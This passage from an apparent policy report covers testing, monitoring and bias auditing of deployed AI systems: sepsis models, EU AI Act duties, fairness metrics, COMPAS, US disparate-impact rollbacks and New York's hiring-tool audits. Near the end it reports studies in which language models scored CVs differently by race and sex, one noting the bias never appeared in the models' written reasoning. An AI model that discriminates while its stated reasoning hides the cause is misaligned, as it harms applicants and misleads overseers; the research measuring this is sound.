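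False alarms remain a burden, because staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study was also not designed to measure the model's effect on deaths, so it cannot show whether the better model saves more lives.

### Testing on site before use

A hospital can find out much of this in advance with a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients but nobody treating them sees the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran one at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, reported in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). They trained the second version of Epic's model on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023, then used it to score 198,494 new ones between March and August 2024. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of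 sepsis. At one threshold that balanced misses against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases under the definition it was trained on, but only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The trial also showed that an average can overstate how well a model works for some patients. Under the same definition, the AUC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and these patients are fairly easy to tell apart from the very ill. The 0.75 figure is far more relevant to a hospital planning to use the alerts on its wards.

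Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not expressly require such a trial. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), the deployer must follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, and inform others and suspend use if a risk appears. The duty closest to local testing is in Article 26(4), which requires a deployer that controls the input data to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital could meet that duty without calculating how often its alerts are right. Federal agencies in the United States, by contrast, must test high-impact AI before they use it.

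Many hospitals test their predictive models voluntarily. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 61% of the hospitals using such models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data.

### Monitoring after release

Even a model that passes its local trial will drift as the people, the data or the setting change. For example, populations age, treatments improve, and staff change how they record things. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one.

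Article 72 therefore requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data, which deployers may supply, throughout the system's life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. It is unclear what providers must do before then. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applicable to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026, apparently because the July postponement did not cover the chapter that contains them. But the requirements that a provider would check such a product against do not apply until August 2028.

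A workable routine for the deployer starts with a log. Each entry should record the input data (including what was missing), the model version, the score and threshold, whether anyone saw the output, what that person did, and eventually the outcome. Without the model version, which is easy to forget, nobody can tell whether a jump in alerts came from a change in the patients or from a software update. The deployer can then track a few measures, some of which can reveal problems long before outcomes are known.

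| Measure | Available after | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible input values | Hours | A form, sensor or laboratory system has changed |
| Share of people flagged | Days | Different people are arriving, or the model has changed |
| Share of flags that staff reject | Days to weeks | More false alarms, or less trust |
| Errors in a random sample of unflagged cases | Weeks | The system misses more than it did |
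| Positive predictive value and sensitivity | Weeks to years | Performance itself has changed |

If a hospital scores 1,000 patients a week and normally flags 12% of them, chance alone will nearly always keep the weekly figure between about 9% and 15% (three standard deviations either way), so a week at 18% calls for an investigation. The deployer should pause the system at once if the data feed breaks, an untested version goes live, or the system has plausibly contributed to a serious injury. For slower declines, the deployer should write down a limit before launch, name someone with the power to switch the system off, and keep the old procedure ready, because a hospital that has stopped screening by hand cannot safely pause the system.

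The true outcome is often known only late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) proposes tracking an earlier outcome as a warning, for example how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to day five. Sometimes the true outcome is never known. An employer, for example, does not learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Checking a random sample of unflagged cases helps where someone can establish the truth, as a benefits office can by examining the file. But detecting rare errors requires large samples. If a reviewer checks 300 unflagged cases and finds no misses, the true miss rate among unflagged cases could still be as high as 1%. Reviewers will find more misses if they also check extra cases just below the threshold for flagging.

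A successful system can appear less accurate than it is, because treatment can prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate if left alone. Doctors treat them all and prevent 20 of the 40 from deteriorating. The records show only 20 correct alerts, so the alarm's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, appears to be 20% instead of 40%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the positive predictive value in the records was off by about 65%, although the model had not changed. A hospital that relied on the recorded figure might stop using a model that was saving lives.

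Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would be the cleanest remedy, but it is hard to defend once staff rely on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues instead correct the performance figures using an estimate of how much the treatment helps. Their method recovered the true performance in simulation, but it needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. So far it also works only for systems that make one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes. The records of unflagged patients are more reliable because no alert changed their care, which is another reason to sample them.

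### Updating a model under a plan approved in advance

A model that drifts can be retrained, but the retrained model is in effect a new product that nobody has tested in use. US medical-device law ordinarily requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That requirement suits hip implants better than software that may need retraining every year, so since December 2022 the law has also allowed a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews together with the device.

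The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the provider will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A provider of software that reads chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, as long as sensitivity stays above an agreed level on a separate set of images. If the retrained version passes, the provider can release it without another submission. If it fails, the old version stays in use. Any change outside the plan goes through the ordinary process. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them at the original assessment.

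These plans remove an incentive to leave an ageing model unchanged, but an update can pass the agreed test and still do worse at a particular hospital, for the reasons the sepsis model illustrates. A hospital should repeat its own checks after each update, which it can do only if the provider announces the update.

The public record gives limited assurance about AI medical devices already on the market. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the FDA's summaries for 692 devices. Fewer than half gave detailed performance results, and 9% included a prospective study after release. Providers may have done tests that the summaries omit, but a hospital choosing a product cannot see them. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting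 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that ordinary use quickly exposed faults that testing had missed.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that spans several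 countries. The provider may submit an incomplete first report.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "indirectly" broadly. If software wrongly rates a patient as low risk and the doctor misses an illness that would otherwise have been easy to find, the software counts as a cause. Many such cases will go through the separate reporting system for medical devices, because the AI Act limits reports about those devices to breaches of fundamental rights.

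Under the Commission's reading, those breaches are reportable only if they interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity. This keeps authorities from being overwhelmed by complaints about single decisions, but one wrongly refused loan is probably not reportable, however badly it affects the applicant. Someone has to notice that many refusals share a cause, and applicants and small deployers may see too few cases to do so. The Dutch citizenship indicator would probably have qualified, but only once somebody had recognised it as an infringement.

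After reporting, the provider must investigate and correct the fault. It may not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause without first telling the authorities. The European Commission's draft includes software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs among such changes. A provider that rushes to release a repaired model could therefore break the rules unintentionally. The deployer can suspend the old model immediately.

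## What counts as bias, and why its measures conflict

A system can be safe on average and still work worse for some groups of people than for others. People usually call such a system biased, but they use the word for three different problems:

- A skewed sample or label is a fault in the data. The sample is skewed if it does not resemble the people the system will assess, as when a skin-cancer model has learned almost entirely from photographs of light skin. The label is the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict. It is skewed if it means different things for different groups, as arrests do when police patrol some districts more heavily than others.
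- Unequal error rates are a pattern in the results. The system wrongly flags, or wrongly misses, a larger share of one group than of another.
- Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion about what an organisation did to people and whether it had a good enough reason.

Any of these can occur without the others. Sound data can produce unequal error rates for purely arithmetical reasons. An accurate prediction can also be unlawful to use. Young men have more car accidents, for example, but EU law has forbidden insurers to set prices by sex since December 2012.

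### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in one hiring decision

Suppose a logistics company uses an AI tool to score applicants for warehouse supervisor and invites everyone who scores above a threshold to an interview. If the tool deducts points for being a woman, or the company sets a higher threshold for women, that is disparate treatment. Even if the company doesn't dislike women and sincerely believes that they leave the job sooner, it is still treating an applicant worse because of her sex.

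Now suppose the tool has no information about sex but deducts points for any gap in employment longer than six months. Women more often stop work to care for children, so fewer of them get an interview. This may be disparate impact, which the US Supreme Court first recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, which excluded many black workers, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well.

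The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out three steps for a claim of this kind under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The applicant must show that a particular practice, here the deduction for gaps, causes the disparity. The company must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", perhaps with records showing that supervisors with long gaps perform worse. If the company does so, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity, such as a shift-planning exercise.

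When an AI tool blends hundreds of features, an applicant can rarely identify the one responsible. Title VII allows a court to treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements. Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden different cut-off scores by sex or race, so the company has to change the test itself rather than lower the threshold for women.

European law has a similar concept to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. An organisation can justify a rule that has this effect by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, or "proportionate" means in British law. In Europe, a less discriminatory alternative counts against the employer's justification, whereas an American applicant has to prove that one exists.

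### The four-fifths rule

European law sets no general figure for how large a disparity must be before it counts as bias. In the United States, four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and generally treat a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact.

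If the logistics company interviews 60 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men, the selection rates are 30% and 50%. The ratio is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, well below 0.8. Showing this gap is only part of the first step of a claim, and the company may still justify its test.

The ratio can overstate or understate a disparity. Three women out of 10 and five men out of 10 also give 0.6, but one more successful woman and one fewer successful man would make the rates equal. With 200 applicants of each sex, a gap this large would arise by chance alone less than once in 10,000 times. The guidelines therefore also consider statistical significance. The ratio also depends on whether it counts successes or failures. If 90% of women and 98% of men pass a background check, the ratio is 0.92, which seems acceptable, but the check rejects women five times as often as men.

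### The main measures and their formulas

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, which don't measure whether the system selected the right people. Statisticians also compare groups by the errors a system makes and by how reliable its flags are. In the formulas below, TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives within one group.

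| Measure | Must be equal in every group | Also called |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | (TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FP + TN + FN) | Statistical parity |
| Equal error rates | False positive rate, FP ÷ (FP + TN), and false negative rate, FN ÷ (FN + TP) | Error rate balance, equalised odds |
| Equal predictive value | Positive predictive value, TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Predictive parity |

A related measure, calibration, applies to scores before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated across groups if, in each group, say, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the predicted trait.

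The argument for equal error rates is that a person who would have repaid a loan should not face a higher risk of refusal because of her ethnicity. Equal predictive value also seems reasonable, since a loan officer should be able to read the label "high risk" the same way for every applicant. Equal selection rates are harder to defend if the groups differ in the predicted trait, though they may suit a setting where nobody trusts the records of who has that trait.

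### Why a system cannot satisfy them all

Suppose a system screens two groups of 1,000 people each for a trait. In group A, 500 people have the trait, and in group B, 300 do. In both groups, the system flags 60% of the people who have the trait, and 60% of the people it flags have it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 500 | 300 |
| Have it, flagged (true positives) | 300 | 180 |
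| Have it, missed (false negatives) | 200 | 120 |
| Do not have it, flagged (false positives) | 200 | 120 |
| Do not have it, passed (true negatives) | 300 | 580 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| **False positive rate** | **200 ÷ 500 = 40%** | **120 ÷ 700 = 17%** |

People without the trait are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, although no one tampered with the system or its data. Group A has more people with the trait, so the system flags more people there. Because flags are equally reliable in both groups, more flags mean more false ones. The people falsely flagged in group A also come from a smaller pool, since only 500 of its members lack the trait, compared with 700 in group B.

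Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the connection as an identity, where *p* is the share of the group that has the trait (the base rate), PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

It follows from the definitions. True positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, the number of false flags per correct one, gives the share of the group that are false positives. Dividing this by 1 − p, the share without the trait, gives the false positive rate. The rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40% for group A and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 17% for group B.

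If *p* differs between two groups, something else in the equation must differ too. Suppose the developer lowers group A's false positive rate to 17%. If flags are to stay 60% reliable, the system can find only 26% of the people with the trait in group A, while it still finds 60% in group B. If the system is to keep finding 60% in both groups, its flags must become 78% reliable in group A. An official would then have good reason to take a flag more seriously for a member of group A. At a given threshold, the only exceptions are a system that flags nobody and one that never raises a false alarm.

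Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the trait receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the trait receive the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. If people with the trait score *y* on average and people without it score *x*, then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p). Two groups with the same *x* and *y* must therefore have the same *p*, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1).

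Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a method can approximately meet all three conditions only if the data are close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a panel of human experts would not avoid the conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument about COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been rated high risk, and those who did reoffend were about half as likely as white defendants who reoffended to have been rated low risk.

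Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. Flores and colleagues, academic critics of ProPublica's analysis, added that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 6,150 defendants and found both sides' figures essentially correct. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had equal predictive value at the thresholds in dispute, but its error rates differed by race. They still differed at a "high risk" threshold of 7, well above ProPublica's threshold of 4, which some critics had called too low.

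In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If flags are equally reliable for both groups and false negative rates are equal, the identity implies that these base rates make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Much of the gap that ProPublica found was therefore a result of the property that Northpointe defended. The gap can still harm a defendant who stays in jail because of a wrong rating, and the base rates may not be a fair record of who committed crimes.

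### Choosing a measure by the harm at stake

One response is to accept the conflict and choose the measure according to which error does the most harm. If a flag brings a penalty, the people harmed most are those the system flags wrongly, so equal false positive rates matter most. Equal false negative rates matter more when a flag brings help, such as a place in a treatment programme, because the system then does the most harm to the people it misses.

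Chouldechova shows how to measure the harm. If flagged people receive a heavier penalty than everyone else, the average penalty for innocent people differs between two groups by the gap between the penalties multiplied by the gap between the groups' false positive rates. Suppose the system in the example above picks benefit claims for checking, and a check delays payment by six months. Honest claimants in group A would then wait on average 6 × (0.40 − 0.17), or about 1.4 months, longer than honest claimants in group B.

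In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act for requiring systems to avoid discriminatory effects without naming any measure of fairness. They think this exposes companies to unpredictable liability, and they propose a public dashboard that shows several measures side by side. The dashboard would reveal which measure a provider had favoured, but if the groups a system assesses have different base rates, its provider would look bad on at least one measure.

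### Questioning the label

Every measure of error is calculated as if the labels were correct. In the COMPAS data, "reoffending" means a new arrest or charge. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, some of the apparent false positives and true positives are misclassified, and no formula can detect this from the same records.

The standard example is a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra support, such as more appointments and dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The system predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It did not use race as an input.

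The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the cutoff for being put forward automatically for the programme, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. This gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly due to black patients' poorer access to care. Selecting patients by illness instead would have raised the black share of those automatically put forward from 18% to 47%.

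The system was nearly unbiased as a predictor of cost, because black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs. A developer who checked only for calibration would have approved it. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the label it predicted from cost to a combination of cost and health, the excess illness among black patients compared with white patients with the same score fell by 84%.

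That remedy was available because hospitals record illness as well as cost. A court has no record of crimes that police never discovered, and an employer that wants to predict "good performance" may have only the ratings of managers whose judgment is in question. In such cases, the developer can at least state what the label measures, so that nobody mistakes an arrest for a crime or, as Dutch officials did, an incorrect form for fraud.

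### Changing what the prediction is used for

A deployer can also leave the model as it is and change what happens after it flags someone. Chouldechova notes that US federal courts use another risk tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to decide who needs more help to avoid reoffending. A false positive there gives someone support they did not need. A benefits office could likewise respond to a high score by calling the family about the missing signature while continuing to pay them.

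When a score is used to offer support, the error rates remain just as unequal, but they matter less. This works best when there is enough help for everyone flagged. If there are 50 places for 500 people, the ranking again determines who goes without. The deployer also has to keep its promise to use the score for support, because the same score could just as easily be used to cut someone off.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

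American civil rights law once gave federal agencies a reason to look for unintended disparities. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority in Executive Order 14281, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports. In a passage that the Justice Department quotes, he rejected disparate-impact liability on the grounds that it creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups.

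The order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect varies by field. It is greatest under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers hospitals, schools and other bodies that receive federal money. Title VI's ban on disparate impact existed only in agency regulations, and after a 2001 Supreme Court ruling only the agencies could enforce it. The Justice Department rescinded its regulation in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The health department has since issued a final rule that does the same, described in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). If a hospital now used the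 cost-based system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the department could act under Title VI only with evidence of intentional discrimination, and nobody appears to have intended that system's disparate impact.

*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that, in lending, the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases in August 2026, in line with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other agencies. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission stopped because it believes such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies decide by race.

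Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, therefore proposed a narrower reading of the statute. It told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the commission's guidelines were unconstitutional. Under this reading, an employer would only need to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are presumed to be job-related. An applicant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

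The opinion mainly argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to discriminate, which resembles the Justice Department's argument against Colorado's 2024 law. Its chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better, and discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that the city had thereby discriminated against those who passed. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, and that because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, an employer that wants to avoid liability will end up hiring by quota.

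Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that former EEOC leaders published on 1 July. They point out that Title VII has since 1964 forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive. They also object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and offers no evidence that employers are hiring by race to avoid claims. On automated hiring, they call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check for unjustified barriers.

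The arithmetic of fairness partly supports both sides. The system in the worked example flags 50% of one group and 30% of the other, a ratio of 0.6, though its flags are equally reliable for both. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence that a system is faulty. But Title VII has never made the ratio decisive, because an employer can defend a test by showing that it predicts performance. The opinion would largely relieve employers of showing this. That matters more for an AI tool than for a typing test, because a typing test is obviously relevant to a typist's job, while the relevance of a model's CV rankings can be established only by checking whether they predict good work. A search for bad intent will usually find only that the developer was trying to make accurate predictions.

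Federal guidance is changing to match the opinion. The federal personnel office removed the *Uniform Guidelines* from its own hiring regulations effective 31 July, though agencies must still use job-related procedures (NT Lakis, *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*). In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also plans to rescind its part of the *Uniform Guidelines*, which contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review, but no final rule appears to have been issued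 by early December.

None of this changes Title VII, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind the courts. Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep following the established three-step test because rejected applicants can still sue and states can enforce their own laws. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing hiring tools for disparities. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.6 between two racial groups and keeps the tool may lose a private lawsuit. If it replaces the tool to narrow the gap, that would be intentional discrimination under the opinion's reasoning, which applies even to race-neutral changes when the motive is to alter the racial balance.

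## Testing a deployed system for bias and reducing it

An employer can weigh that legal risk only if it knows how its tool treats different groups. Employers usually find out through a bias audit, which compares the tool's results for real people across those groups. The choices an auditor makes before calculating anything can substantially change the audit's findings.

### How an audit works

The auditor first chooses which decision to test. In the earlier example, a logistics company's tool passed 60 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men to interview. Suppose managers then hire six women and six men. An audit of the hires alone would find no disparity, although the tool had rejected 140 women and 100 men. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test at an earlier stage, so an audit should cover each stage separately.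 It should also cover the targeting of job advertisements, because people who never saw the advertisement are missing from the applicant records.

The auditor next chooses which groups to compare and which people to count in each. If the job requires a forklift licence, counting unlicensed applicants would mix the effect of the licence rule with the effect of the tool. But leaving out everyone the company calls "unqualified" may hide the bias if it comes from how the company defines qualifications. The choice of measure depends partly on the data available. Selection rates require only the tool's output, while error rates also require knowing whether each person was in fact suitable for the job, which an employer never learns about the applicants it rejected.

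A ratio of pass rates is unreliable when either group is small. If the tool passes 8 of 20 applicants over 60 and 200 of 400 younger ones, the ratio is exactly 0.8, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 1.38. The data are therefore consistent with either a severe disadvantage or a clear advantage for the older applicants. The auditor should publish the interval, and can pool several months of data if the tool has not changed. In a sample this small, "no statistically significant difference" means only that the auditor could not tell whether the tool favors one group.

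Many applicants decline to state their sex or ethnicity. Suppose a tool passes 200 of 400 men, 180 of 400 women, and 40 of 200 people who did not state their sex. Among those who answered, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9. If all 200 who did not answer were women, the true ratio would be 0.73. In the worst case, the 40 who passed were all men and the 160 who failed were all women, and the ratio would be 0.59. Reporting this worst case takes little extra work and shows how much the result depends on the missing answers.

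An auditor who checks one trait at a time can miss bias. If a tool passes 60 of 100 black men, 40 of 100 black women, 40 of 100 white men and 60 of 100 white women, the pass rate is 50% for each sex and each race. Yet black women pass at only two-thirds the rate of white women. Combining traits makes the groups smaller, however, and adds comparisons. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level, one will on average look significant by chance. A careful auditor names the main comparisons in advance and checks any unexpected result on new data.

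### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to make such audits compulsory. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. It applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess applicants or candidates for promotion, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out the duties:

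- An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, calculating selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least 10 business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

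The auditor may not use software to guess people's ethnicity or sex, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data and may use test data if the real data are too sparse. The employer does not have to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that in New York these laws cover an AI tool's disparate impact and require the employer itself to show that no less discriminatory practice would serve the purpose.

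For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.43.

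Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the published documents as a job seeker would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the score and a recruiter's rating equally can decide that it has nothing to audit. An employer might also use no such tool, send its notices by email, or have an audit that its lawyers prefer not to publish. An outsider cannot distinguish between these cases, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

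In the audits they did find, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. This may reflect which employers publish more than how fair hiring tools are, since employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They found missing demographic data, unclear pooling of several employers' data and questionable test data. Many tools that appeared to meet the four-fifths rule could fail it once the researchers accounted for people whose group was unknown.

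The city did little to correct any of this. The New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025 as audit 2024-N-6. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies that outside researchers already knew to have published audits, and had found one problem. The Comptroller's reviewers found 17 potential violations among the same companies, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The 17 are individual issues rather than companies, and the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing, since all 32 companies had published something.

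The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect hotline would probably bring in few complaints, because applicants who received no notice have no reason to suspect a tool was used.

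Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 findings fully. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement in general and advises companies to list their hiring tools, although the department's early initiatives have mostly concerned prices and subscriptions. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

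An employer that publishes an audit that found bias gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Connecticut has tried to reduce that deterrent. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a state law, taking effect in October 2027, that requires no audit but lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. The law rewards testing but doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company sees the results.

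### Identical applications with different names

Correspondence testing avoids the problem of missing group data, because the tester invents the applicants. Economists used it on human recruiters long before anyone used it on AI. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs, and reported in 2004 that CVs with typically white names received 50% more interview calls than equivalent CVs with typically black names.

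To test an AI tool, the tester takes a set of realistic CVs and makes several copies of each, changing only the name. The tool scores every copy using the employer's job description and instructions. Because a language model may score the same CV differently each time, the tester repeats the run and compares average scores or pass rates between the copies. Any consistent difference must come from the name.

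In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five widely used models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Even a small difference matters because the same model may screen applicants for thousands of employers, so a rejected applicant can meet the same bias again at the next company.

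Earlier researchers had found that simply instructing a language model not to discriminate could remove bias from its hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks made the tests more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias returned, with interview rates differing by up to 12% in favour of black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. Karvonen and Marks then identified the patterns in the models' internal activity that correspond to race and sex and neutralised them, which usually brought the difference below 1%.

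The two studies had similar results for women but opposite results for black men. They used different prompts and mostly different models, and newer models have since overtaken all of those tested. Published results are therefore a poor guide to how a particular employer's tool behaves today, so the employer needs to test its own model with its own instructions, and test again after each update.

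A clean result also shows only that the tool did not react to the names, which may suggest social class or age as well as ethnicity. A tool that ignores names but deducts points for career gaps would pass and still reject more women. An audit of real applicants can find that problem, so the two methods work best together.

### Why deleting the protected trait often fails

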